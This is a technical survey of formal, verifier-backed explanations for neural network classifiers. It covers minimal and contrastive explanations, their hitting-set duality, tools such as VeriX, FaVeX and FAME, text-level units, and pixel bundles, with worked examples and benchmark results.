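# Choosing the units in which formal explanations of neural networks are expressed

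## What a formal explanation proves

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training produces the function as a long chain of arithmetic, and reading the arithmetic does not reveal why a particular image got the label "7". Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. Two of its best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input in question. They are quick, but they do not guarantee that the reasons they produce are the network's own. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) illustrates the risk with a skin-disease model that is explained as depending only on a patient's lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. Such an explanation would be wrong and could also hide a bias.

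A formal explanation states some facts about an input, with a proof that the network gives the same label to every input that shares those facts. For example, it might state the values of 40 pixels in an image, with a proof that the network labels every image with those pixel values a 7. The proof does not show that the label is correct, and a misread digit has formal explanations too. An explanation's units are the smallest things it can include or leave out, which in this example are single pixels. Its vocabulary is the full set of units, together with the statements that can be made about them.

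Two 2018 papers set out the idea. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) took it from Boolean logic, where a prime implicant is a set of conditions that together make a formula true, but no longer guarantee it if any one is removed. Their example is a university admissions classifier with four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four is admitted, and that decision has three prime implicants. Work experience and good grades are enough, and so are two different sets of three features. A single decision can therefore have several correct explanations of different lengths.

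Later that year, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) used abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it, to explain neural networks. The observation is the label, the hypotheses are the input values, and the background theory is the network, written as a set of constraints. The literature has never settled on one name for these explanations, and "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" mostly mean the same thing.

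### Definitions

Let f be the classifier and let its units carry the numbers 1 to m. X is the set of all possible inputs, v is the input to explain, and c = f(v) is its label. A set S of units is a **sufficient explanation** if

for every x in X: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c.

This means that if the units in S keep their present values, the label stays the same whatever the values of the other units, which are called the free units. The range of the guarantee is the set of cases covered by "for every". Here it is the whole input space, including images that no camera would produce.

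The set of all units is always sufficient, and useless. A **minimal explanation** is a sufficient explanation S from which no unit can go:

for every j in S there is an x in X with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S except j, and f(x) ≠ c.

A **minimum explanation** is a sufficient explanation with the fewest units:

|S| ≤ |T| for every sufficient explanation T.

Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can be much larger than the minimum.

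A **contrastive explanation** approaches the decision from the other side. It is a set C of units such that

there is an x in X with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and f(x) ≠ c,

and no proper subset of C has this property. It names a smallest group of units whose change can alter the label while everything else stays fixed. The word "can" is important, because the definition asks for one change that works and many other changes to the same units may do nothing. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, match minimal explanations to the question "Why this label?" and contrastive ones to "Why not some other label?".

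### A classifier with three inputs

An example classifier takes three inputs, each 0 or 1. It returns 1 when x₃ is 1 or when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1,1,1), with label 1. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) illustrates the same definitions with a small network that has the same minimal explanations at this input. Three units have only eight subsets to try.

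| Units held at 1 | An input that agrees on them and gets label 0 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | no |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | no |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | no |
| {3} | does not exist | yes; minimal and minimum |
| {1,2} | does not exist | yes; minimal |
| {1,3} | does not exist | yes, but 1 can go |
| {2,3} | does not exist | yes, but 2 can go |
| {1,2,3} | does not exist | yes, trivially |

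So the minimal explanations are {1,2} and {3}. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of inputs whose change brings the label to 0. Changing a single input is not enough. If only x₃ changes, x₁ and x₂ keep the label at 1, and if only x₁ or x₂ changes, x₃ keeps it at 1. Changing both x₁ and x₂ also leaves the label at 1, because x₃ is unchanged. Changing x₁ and x₃ gives (0,1,0), and changing x₂ and x₃ gives (1,0,0). Both have label 0, so the contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}.

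All of this applies to a single input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) also covers a global version, in which a set of units must be sufficient at every input. In the example, only {1,2,3} meets this condition, because each of the three units alone determines the label at some input.

Each minimal explanation shares a unit with each contrastive explanation. {3} shares unit 3 with both {1,3} and {2,3}, while {1,2} shares unit 1 with {1,3} and unit 2 with {2,3}. A set that shares an element with every set in a collection is called a hitting set of that collection. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They derived this from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

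If a set S shares no unit with some contrastive explanation C, then fixing S leaves all of C free, and a change to C can alter the label, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with v on S but gets another label. The units on which that input differs from v contain a contrastive explanation, and S shares no unit with it. Sufficient explanations are therefore the hitting sets, which share at least one unit with every contrastive explanation, and minimal ones are the hitting sets from which no unit can be removed without missing a contrastive explanation.

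### How a verifier checks and finds explanations

A real network has too many possible inputs to list them all, as the table does, so a verifier does the check. A verifier is a program that proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. To test a candidate S, it checks whether any input agrees with v on S but gets a label other than c. If it proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient. Otherwise it returns such an input as a counterexample. For the candidate {1} in the example, the counterexample would be (1,0,0).

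One way to answer the question is to translate the network into equations. Most networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In the 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues give each such neuron a yes/no variable that records which of the two it does. Once all these variables have values, the rest is linear, and a standard optimisation solver can search the combinations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how newer verifiers instead compute a lower bound, over all permitted inputs, on the gap between the scores for label c and its closest rival. A bound above zero proves that every permitted input gets label c. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two according to the sign of one neuron's input and bounds each half separately, splitting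 again where needed. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

Finding a minimal explanation with a verifier takes one query per unit. The procedure starts with S containing every unit and goes through the units in some order, checking whether S is still sufficient without each one. If it is, the procedure drops that unit permanently; if the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure keeps it. In the order 1, 2, 3, it drops unit 1 (since {2,3} is sufficient), drops unit 2 (since {3} is) and keeps unit 3, which leaves {3}. In the order 3, 2, 1, it drops unit 3 and keeps the other two, which leaves {1,2}. Both explanations are minimal, and which one a user sees depends only on the order.

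A single pass is enough because a sufficient set stays sufficient when units are added. Suppose the procedure keeps unit j. S only shrinks after that, so if the final S were sufficient without j, the larger S at the time would have been too, and the procedure would have dropped j. Wu and colleagues point out that the pass also yields a counterexample for every unit it keeps, an input that shows how the label changes once that unit is also freed.

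Minimum explanations are harder to compute than minimal ones. The 2018 algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues records which units changed in each counterexample and repeatedly proposes a smallest set that includes at least one unit from each of these groups. On the example it first proposes the empty set, and the verifier might return (0,0,0), in which all three units changed. Every sufficient explanation must therefore include at least one unit from {1,2,3}. The algorithm tries {1} and gets (1,0,0), which adds the requirement {2,3}. It then tries {2} and gets (0,1,0), which adds {1,3}. The smallest set that meets all three requirements is now {3}, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. No smaller set could be, since every sufficient explanation must meet all the requirements. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of units, so most work on neural networks settles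 for minimal explanations. Bassan and Katz use small contrastive explanations to bound how far a minimal explanation can be from the minimum. For instance, a unit that can change the label on its own must be in every sufficient explanation.

Real verifiers also run out of time. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, treat a timeout as if the verifier had found a counterexample, and keep the unit. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, because the procedure drops a unit only when it has a proof that it can, but the explanation may no longer be minimal. In a nine-input illustration by De Palma and colleagues, the procedure keeps inputs 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier found a counterexample only for input 6 and reached no answer for the other two. They propose marking such units as unknown, so that readers can distinguish them from inputs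 shown to matter.

### Explanations that hold only nearby

A guarantee over all of X is severe. The free pixels may turn into any pattern at all, so the explanation often has to hold a great many others in place. A common remedy is to restrict the guarantee to inputs within a distance ε of v:

for every x in X: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = c.

Here ‖x − v‖ is a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one unit or the sum of all the changes. The other definitions gain the same extra condition, and Huang and Marques-Silva show that the hitting-set duality still holds. An adversarial example is an input close to v that gets a different label. Researchers had already built many programs that search for such inputs or prove that none exist, and the restriction allows some of them to serve as the verifier. Such a program must be able to hold chosen units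 fixed, must report only genuine adversarial examples, and must never answer that none exists when one does. A program that only searches is not enough, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that a set is sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that the explanation is no longer globally valid, but that computing it becomes about as hard as deciding robustness to adversarial examples, apart from the number of units to go through.

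The allowed distance can change the explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier on three real numbers that returns 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, again at (1,1,1). With no limit on the changes, the only minimal explanation is {1,2,3}, because changing x₁ alone can break the first condition and raising x₂ or x₃ alone can break the second. If the changes may add up to at most 1, {1} is enough, because with x₁ fixed at 1, x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3, and the label stays the same as long as that sum is at most 4.

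In the example with binary inputs, let the distance be the number of inputs that change. At ε = 2 the explanations are the same as before. At ε = 1 no permitted change alters the label, so there are no contrastive explanations and the empty set is the only minimal explanation. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) notes this special case. An empty explanation means that the network's label is stable throughout the chosen neighbourhood, so finding out which units matter requires a larger ε. A set that is sufficient at one distance is also sufficient at every smaller distance but may fail at a larger one, so an explanation is hard to interpret without its ε.

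### Cutting the network in two

A network computes in layers, and one can split it between any two of them. The first part, the encoder g, turns the input into an internal representation, which is a list of numbers. The second part, the head h, turns that representation into a label, so f(x) = h(g(x)). The definitions then apply to the head alone, with parts of the representation as units.

The three-input classifier can be cut naturally into an encoder and a head. The encoder computes two values, a = (x₁ and x₂) and b = x₃, and the head returns 1 when a or b is 1. The encoder maps the input (1,1,1) to the representation (1,1), for which the head's minimal explanations are {a} and {b}. Each contains one unit, whereas the explanations over the original inputs were {1,2} and {3}.

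*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses such a cut to explain image classifiers in terms of concepts, which are properties with human names, matched to directions in the representation. In the paper, a set of concepts is sufficient if the head returns the same label whichever of the other concepts are erased from the representation. With n other concepts, the guarantee covers 2ⁿ edited versions of one image's representation rather than a range of images, so it differs in kind from the guarantees above.

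### Three choices behind every formal explanation

Every formal explanation depends on a choice of units, which may be pixels, words, groups of either, or parts of an internal representation. The choice affects even the size of the explanation, as shown by {a}, which has one element, and {1,2}, which has two.

The definitions above allow only one kind of statement about a unit, that unit i keeps its value. For a pixel with brightness 0.7, one could instead say that its brightness is above 0.5. This statement covers more inputs, so it is harder to prove sufficient, but a reader learns more from it when the proof succeeds.

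The remaining choice is how the free units may vary. They may take any value, or any value within ε, or, in the concept version, each may be kept or removed. Izza and Marques-Silva also allow a constraint that rules out inputs of no interest. If the constraint in the example is that x₁ and x₂ are equal, then x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so {1} is sufficient on its own and the minimal explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}.

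A looser option is to draw the free units at random and require only that the label stay the same with probability at least δ. If each input in the original example is 0 or 1 with equal chance, holding x₁ at 1 keeps the label in three cases out of four, so {1} qualifies at δ = 0.75 although it is not sufficient. These probabilistic explanations can be much shorter, but a single pass of the deletion procedure no longer guarantees a minimal one. Holding one more unit fixed can lower the probability, so a unit that had to stay earlier may become removable later. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, whose ordinary minimal explanations can be found in polynomial time.

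## Single pixels and words as units

The most direct units are the network's inputs, such as pixels for an image classifier or words for a text classifier. Suppose an explanation for classifying an image as a "7" consists of 180 of its 784 pixels, with ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The proof then covers every image in which those 180 pixels keep their exact values and each of the other 604 varies independently by up to 0.05.

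No other unit supports a stronger statement about the network itself. The proof covers the whole computation from input to label, so it does not depend on where someone divides the network or on whether a concept detector works. The free pixels can vary independently, so the proof covers faint shadows, sensor noise and patterns that an attacker has computed pixel by pixel. Minimality is also strictest at this level, because no single pixel can be removed from a minimal explanation, whereas one built from larger units may contain many pixels that the decision did not need.

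A pixel in a colour image is itself a group of three numbers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, fix or free all three together, which gives a 32-by-32 image 1,024 units instead of 3,072. They also checked how often Anchors, a faster and widely used method, produces sufficient explanations. Anchors looks for features that nearly guarantee the label and tests them on random samples, without proving that they are sufficient. On 100 images from each of three standard datasets, its explanations were sufficient for 25% of MNIST's handwritten digits, 17% of GTSRB's traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the provable explanations took between two minutes and nearly three hours.

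### VeriX and the order of the pixels

VeriX (Wu et al., 2022) applies the deletion procedure to images. It uses the verifier Marabou, and each query is an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks.

The order in which pixels are tried determines which minimal explanation results, so Wu and colleagues rank the pixels first. They change each pixel individually, either to zero or to its opposite brightness, and measure how far the network's confidence in its label falls. They then try to free the least sensitive pixels first. For MNIST digits, using a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each and ε = 0.05, the explanations averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. A random order gave 294 pixels. For GTSRB signs, using a small convolutional network and ε = 0.005, the explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 14 minutes, compared with 384 pixels for a random order.

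The digit explanations contain a lot of black background. To label an image a "2", the network also has to rule out other digits, and white pixels along the left or in the middle could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3. A third test used a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline using a camera on the wing. Those explanations contain the line and an area at the bottom of the picture where the line is sometimes absent.

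Computing explanations for larger convolutional networks took 83 minutes per image on MNIST and 3.6 hours on GTSRB, both at ε = 0.03. To handle still larger networks, Wu and colleagues dropped the exhaustive search and relied on quick bounds alone, which often leave a question undecided. They could then explain a network with 106,416 ReLU neurons in 2.4 hours per image, but the explanations were no longer guaranteed to be minimal. On the small MNIST network, the same shortcut raised the average explanation size from 181 pixels to 331. A large explanation can therefore result from a weak verifier as much as from the network.

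### Proofs on a smaller network

VeriX+, the 2024 successor, tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can be left out of the explanation, one query replaces many. If not, the program splits the batch in half and tries again. De Palma and colleagues reran both strategies with the same verifier on a network with 20 ReLUs. Batches cut the average time on MNIST from 183 seconds to 65 and led to explanations of the same size.

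Bassan and colleagues instead reduce the computation each query needs. They merge neurons that behave alike to produce a smaller network. For each label, this network outputs a range of scores that always contains the original network's score. If the winning label's range lies above all the others, the proof also holds for the original network.

Their toy network has three inputs between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is (0,1,1), which belongs to class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the original network's scores stay within [15,22] for class 1 and [46,55] for class 2. Merging three hidden neurons widens these ranges to [12,28] and [31,59]. They still do not overlap, so inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient to guarantee class 2. With only input 3 fixed, the merged network gives [4,28] and [17,59], which overlap even though input 3 is in fact sufficient. Splitting one neuron off again narrows the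 ranges to [8,22] and [37,55], which no longer overlap and so confirm that input 3 is sufficient.

The full method starts with 10% of the neurons. When a proof fails, it runs the counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the pixel stays in the explanation; otherwise the method adds back another 10% of the neurons and repeats the query. It produces the same minimal explanation as the plain procedure, in 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB.

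### FaVeX

FaVeX, which De Palma and colleagues released in December 2025, starts with batches but switches to single pixels once a batch of one has failed, because large removable groups are rare after that point. Since consecutive queries differ by only about one pixel, FaVeX reuses the verifier's case splits from the previous query and searches for a counterexample by starting from the last near miss and changing only the new pixel. On a network with 100 ReLUs, explanations of CIFAR-10 images take 14 seconds with FaVeX, compared with 468 seconds when pixels are tested one at a time from the start.

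De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 24,600 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000, allowing 60 seconds per query. Standard explanations took from 45 minutes to over seven hours per image, and the verifier found no counterexample in any of these runs. Every pixel in the explanations was kept because a query ended without an answer, so no particular pixel was shown to be necessary.

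The proposed remedy, the verifier-optimal explanation, keeps undecided pixels in the explanation as unknowns but lets their values vary in all later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and a pixel with a counterexample counts as confirmed.

| Network, dataset and ε | Standard explanation | Verifier-optimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 248 pixels, 0 confirmed; 45 min | 255 pixels, 160 confirmed; 10 min |
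| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461 pixels, 0 confirmed; 2 h 30 min | 462 pixels, 210 confirmed; 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 452 pixels, 0 confirmed; 3 h 59 min | 457 pixels, 207 confirmed; 1 h 14 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 731 pixels, 0 confirmed; 7 h 5 min | 733 pixels, 467 confirmed; 1 h 49 min |

These averages come from ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7.

A confirmed pixel may still be unnecessary. In the nine-input illustration, the standard run kept inputs 6, 7 and 9. In the new version, input 7 is allowed to vary after the verifier times out on it, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for inputs 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6,7,8,9}, with only 7 marked as unknown. Yet the standard run had already proved that input 8 can be left out as long as 7 stays fixed. Confirming input 8 therefore shows only that it can change the decision in combination with an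 undecided input, not that the explanation needs it.

### FAME

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once without going through them in order. Separate checks would not justify this. In the three-input classifier, either unit 1 or unit 3 can be free, but not both. FAME therefore uses a bound that adds up the effects of a whole group. For each rival label i, and for any permitted change to the pixels in a group A,

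score of i − score of c ≤ bᵢ + (sum of cᵢⱼ over all pixels j in A).

Here bᵢ is the bound at the unchanged image, and cᵢⱼ is the most that pixel j can add in favour of label i. If the right-hand side is at most zero for every rival, all of A can be free. Choosing A is like packing as many items as possible into a bag with several limits, because each free pixel uses up part of the limit −bᵢ for every rival i.

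Finding the best packing is NP-hard with more than two labels, so FAME picks pixels one at a time. It calculates what share of each budget a pixel would use, and picks the pixel whose largest share is smallest. In the paper's example, the budgets are 10 and 20. Pixel 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so FAME picks pixel 3 and then pixel 1. Adding pixel 2 would bring the total for the first budget to 12, which is over the limit of 10, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation.

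The bounds become looser as more pixels change. FAME therefore computes them for images in which at most m pixels change, frees up to m pixels, and recomputes the bounds with those pixels already free. An optional last stage runs VeriX+ on the remaining pixels to reach a truly minimal explanation. The comparison below uses small networks, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME with exact last stage |
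|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME is faster than VeriX+ in every case but one, where the two are equally fast. Its explanations are not always smaller, however, and on the fully connected GTSRB network they are 6% larger.

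Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a ResNet, a network with connections that skip layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The paper reports 241 free pixels for the full pipeline, which is hard to reconcile with the 476 because the later steps should only free more. By either figure, more than half of the image remains in the explanation.

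CNN-7, with 17.2 million parameters, is the largest network that any of these methods has handled. It was trained with a method from work on provable robustness that makes networks easier to verify. De Palma and colleagues themselves call networks of this size small by the standards of real applications.

### Words, tokens and embedding coordinates

Text classifiers need a different definition of a small change, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. They first turn each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and words they treat alike tend to have similar embeddings. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) uses the space of embeddings to define what may replace a word. Its units are whole words, so an explanation either fixes all the coordinates of a word's embedding or lets them all vary.

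They tried two sets of replacements. One contains every point within ε of the word's embedding, though few of these points correspond to words. The other is the smallest axis-aligned box containing the embeddings of the k words nearest to the original. If three neighbours lie at (1,2), (3,1) and (2,4), the box runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 1 to 4 on the second. The proof then covers every combination in which each free word is replaced by one of its neighbours. It also covers points such as (3,4), which may not correspond to any word, so an explanation can contain more words than it would need if only real words could be replacements.

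With no limit on replacements, La Malfa and colleagues expect most explanations to contain the entire text. A small limit can have the same effect. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" is the whole review. The choice of embedding also affects what the guarantee means. Theirs was trained on the sentiment task itself, which moves words of similar sentiment closer together. The proof therefore shows that the prediction stays the same when a free word is replaced by words that mostly share its sentiment, but it does not cover replacing the word with its opposite.

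The method looks for the smallest explanation, or for the one with the lowest total penalty if the user assigns each word a penalty. It adapts the hitting-set algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues by generating batches of counterexamples that change only a few words, since these narrow the search more than counterexamples that change many. The user can also require or forbid particular words. If no sufficient explanation exists without the director's name, changing the name alone can alter the label, and La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased. They tested the method on fully connected and convolutional networks, with film reviews and tweets of up to 100 words.

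Most current language models are transformers, which read tokens. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one, so an explanation in tokens could include part of a word and leave the rest free to vary. Tokens are still discrete choices from a fixed list, which has 50,257 entries in the 2019 model GPT-2, so ten free tokens allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must try them all in the worst case. It also notes that distances between embeddings do not correspond to changes in a string.

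Embedding coordinates are a third possible unit, and the easiest for existing verifiers to handle. In a small experiment on medical questions, Bassan and colleagues obtained explanations averaging 6.7 units in under a second. But these units appear to be embedding coordinates, so the explanations do not show which words were responsible.

Recent work on transformers checks related properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the output stays the same when the embedded input moves slightly, in a 4.4-million-parameter version of BERT and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Its bounds need a safety factor calibrated by experiment. With a factor of 2, none of 450 test cases was wrong, which supports the bounds but does not prove them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check small circuits over a declared set of prompts. At GPT-2's scale, it verifies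 a purpose-built circuit that closes quotation marks, not the original model's own mechanism. Neither paper computes a sufficient explanation in words or tokens. The deletion procedure could use a robustness check like the one for BERT as its verifier, with one query per word, but only if the check's bounds were proven.

### Hundreds of pixels

An explanation that contains 731 of an image's 1,024 pixels leaves out little and is too long to go through pixel by pixel. Reducing ε can shorten explanations, but it also weakens their guarantee. In the MNIST experiments of Bassan and colleagues, explanations averaged 219 pixels at ε = 0.012 and 59 at ε = 0.007. Wu and colleagues suggest showing several values of ε together in a map that colours each pixel according to the largest ε at which it becomes free. In the map for one "0", the shape of the digit is visible, although at ε = 0.01 every pixel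 is free and the explanation contains none.

A defender can also say that people look at an explanation as a picture, so the number of pixels matters less than their arrangement. On traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in Bassan and colleagues' explanations fell within the area that human annotators had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This shows that the pictures are tidy, but it is weaker evidence that they are informative, because a network that relied on the background should get explanations outside the sign. The objection about size still applies to the larger networks, where even the confirmed pixels number in the hundreds.

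### Many explanations for one decision

For each of ten MNIST digits, Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with 100 random pixel orders. The explanations varied widely in size, and ordering the pixels by sensitivity almost always gave a smaller one. They propose size as a rough sign of how far to trust an explanation. But all of these explanations are proven sufficient in the same sense, so a smaller one is easier to read but no truer. Fixing the order makes the result repeatable, and FAME's greedy selection makes most of the process independent of the order, but both approaches still pick one explanation among many.

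The harm comes mainly from inferring too much from the units an explanation leaves out. VeriX calls the free pixels "irrelevant", but in the three-input classifier the explanation {3} leaves out units 1 and 2, which together form another explanation. A free pixel is one that can vary without changing the decision while the chosen pixels stay fixed. Readers interested in a particular pixel or word can avoid the problem by testing it directly, as in the test with the director's name. A single query that frees only that unit shows whether it can change the label by itself, and the answer does not depend on the order in which units are considered.

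### Images that could never occur

Since free pixels vary independently, most of the images a proof covers look like the original with fine static on top, and an explanation may have to include pixels only to guard against such images. A small ε also leaves out ordinary changes. Moving a digit one pixel to the left changes the pixels along its edges from black to white, a much larger change than an ε of 0.05 allows. In text, replacing each free word separately can produce sentences that nobody would write.

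For security, the unrealistic images may be the ones that matter, because an attacker can submit them. For other purposes, the natural response is to add a domain constraint, like the one Izza and Marques-Silva use to rule out inputs of no interest. This can only help shorten explanations, because every sufficient set remains sufficient and other sets may become sufficient too.

The amount of extra computation depends on the constraint. Separate limits on each pixel add almost none, because verifiers already work with such intervals. FAME requires these intervals to have no gaps, so a unit that may equal 1 or 4 must be allowed every value in between. A verifier that uses an optimisation solver can add a simple relation, such as two neighbouring pixels having equal brightness, as one more equation. A verifier that relies on interval bounds would have to approximate or ignore the relation,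 which keeps the proof valid but loses some or all of the constraint's benefit.

The condition "looks like a photograph" has no short formula. The obvious way to express it is with a second network that generates or recognises realistic images, but each of the hundreds of queries would then have to cover both networks. In the worst case, every additional neuron the verifier has to split doubles the work. A single CIFAR-10 image already takes seven hours, which leaves little time for a second network. Wu and colleagues suggest only that a suitable ε can keep counterexamples realistic, and neither FaVeX nor FAME reports timings for constraints of this kind. The guarantee would also inherit the second network's mistakes. If that network had never learned to produce snow-covered traffic signs, the proof would not cover them, and nothing in the explanation would show that they were missing.

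## Groups of pixels as units

An explanation that would otherwise list several hundred pixels can be made shorter by grouping the pixels and including or omitting only whole groups. The groups are usually superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels such as a stretch of sky. Bassan and Katz use the broader term "bundle" for any group in a fixed partition of the inputs, and show how to prove explanations made of bundles.

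### Bundles and the pixels inside them

A partition divides the inputs 1 to m into bundles that do not overlap and together contain every input. For a set E of bundles, let ∪E be the set of all inputs in those bundles. E is a sufficient explanation if

for every x in X: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in ∪E, then f(x) = c.

Bassan and Katz prove that the inputs in a bundle explanation together form an explanation in the ordinary sense. This follows from writing S for ∪E in the condition above, which gives the definition of a sufficient explanation over single inputs. The converse follows in the same way, so a set of bundles is sufficient exactly when the set of pixels in those bundles is sufficient. Both results also hold if the guarantee covers only inputs within ε of v. The deletion procedure and the verifier stay the same, except that each query tests a bundle instead of a pixel.

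The theorem relies on each pixel in a free bundle being able to take any permitted value, whatever its neighbours do. Bassan and Katz leave for future work a version in which the pixels of a free bundle can change only in a coordinated way. The theorem would fail for that version, as the three-input classifier shows. The classifier returns 1 when x₃ is 1 or when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, so the input (0,1,1) has label 1. Suppose inputs 1 and 3 form a bundle that can either stay as it is or flip both of its values. With x₂ fixed, the only other case is (1,1,0), which also has label 1, so {2} would count as sufficient. But {2} is not sufficient over single inputs, because (0,1,0) has label 0.

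An explanation that is minimal in bundles may not be minimal in pixels, even if the pixels are independent. Minimal in bundles means only that no whole bundle can be removed. A bundle must be kept whole if any of its pixels is needed, so the explanation may include pixels that are not needed.

### How a partition can hide an input

At the input (1,1,1), the three-input classifier has the minimal explanations {1,2} and {3}. Three inputs allow five partitions:

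| Partition | Inputs in each minimal bundle explanation | Inputs that never appear |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2} and {3} | none |
| {1,2}, {3} | {1,2} and {3} | none |
| {1}, {2,3} | {2,3} | 1 |
| {1,3}, {2} | {1,3} | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} | none |

With the partition {1}, {2,3}, fixing the first bundle is not enough, because (1,0,0) has label 0. Fixing the second is enough, so {2,3} is the only minimal bundle explanation. It includes x₂ only because x₂ shares a bundle with x₃, which would suffice on its own. It omits x₁, although x₁ belongs to the original explanation {1,2}, because fixing x₂ also fixes x₃, and then x₁ is no longer needed. With the partition {1,2}, {3}, the minimal bundle explanations are the two original ones, because the bundles match the way the classifier combines its inputs.

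The partition therefore determines which inputs can appear relevant, but it cannot exclude a pixel that can change the label by itself. Any bundle containing such a pixel can also change the label, so every sufficient explanation must include that bundle. An input can be left out only if others must change with it to affect the label, as with x₁. Including an unnecessary pixel in a necessary bundle is easier to correct. Running the deletion procedure again on the single inputs in {2,3} removes x₂ and leaves {3}, which is minimal in the original sense. This second pass cannot recover {1,2}, because x₁ is already free when it starts.

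### Digits and clothing

Bassan and Katz tested bundles on two small networks, one for MNIST digits and one for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in ten categories. Both networks take 784 pixels and have hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. The digit network labels 96.6% of images correctly and the clothing network 87.6%. For each dataset, they explained the 100 images on which the network was least confident, with a limit of one hour per image. They formed the bundles with Quickshift, a standard segmentation algorithm, and used LIME's importance scores to decide which bundles or pixels to try first.

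| | Digits, bundles | Digits, pixels | Clothing, bundles | Clothing, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within an hour | 100% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time | 115 s | 3,265 s | 120 s | 141 s |
| Size compared with the minimum pixel explanation | at most 5.13 times | at most 1.61 times | at most 1.62 times | at most 1.23 times |
| Size compared with the minimum bundle explanation | at most 1.49 times | – | at most 1.15 times | – |

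Computing explanations for digits was at least 28 times faster with bundles than with individual pixels. The true speedup is larger, because 84% of the pixel runs hit the time limit. On clothing, where the pixel runs were already quick, bundles cut the time by only 15%. Newer pixel-level methods, such as those of De Palma and colleagues and Boumazouza and colleagues, would probably reduce the speedup on digits.

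Bundles save time but make explanations larger, though the figure of 5.13 probably overstates by how much. Bassan and Katz do not know the size of the minimum explanation, so they divide the size of the explanation they find by a proven lower bound on the minimum. Bundles weaken that bound. If a bundle can change the label by itself, this proves only that every pixel-level explanation contains at least one of its pixels, so a bundle of 20 pixels may add just 1 to the bound. The published averages do not show how much of the 5.13 is real excess and how much comes from the weak bound.

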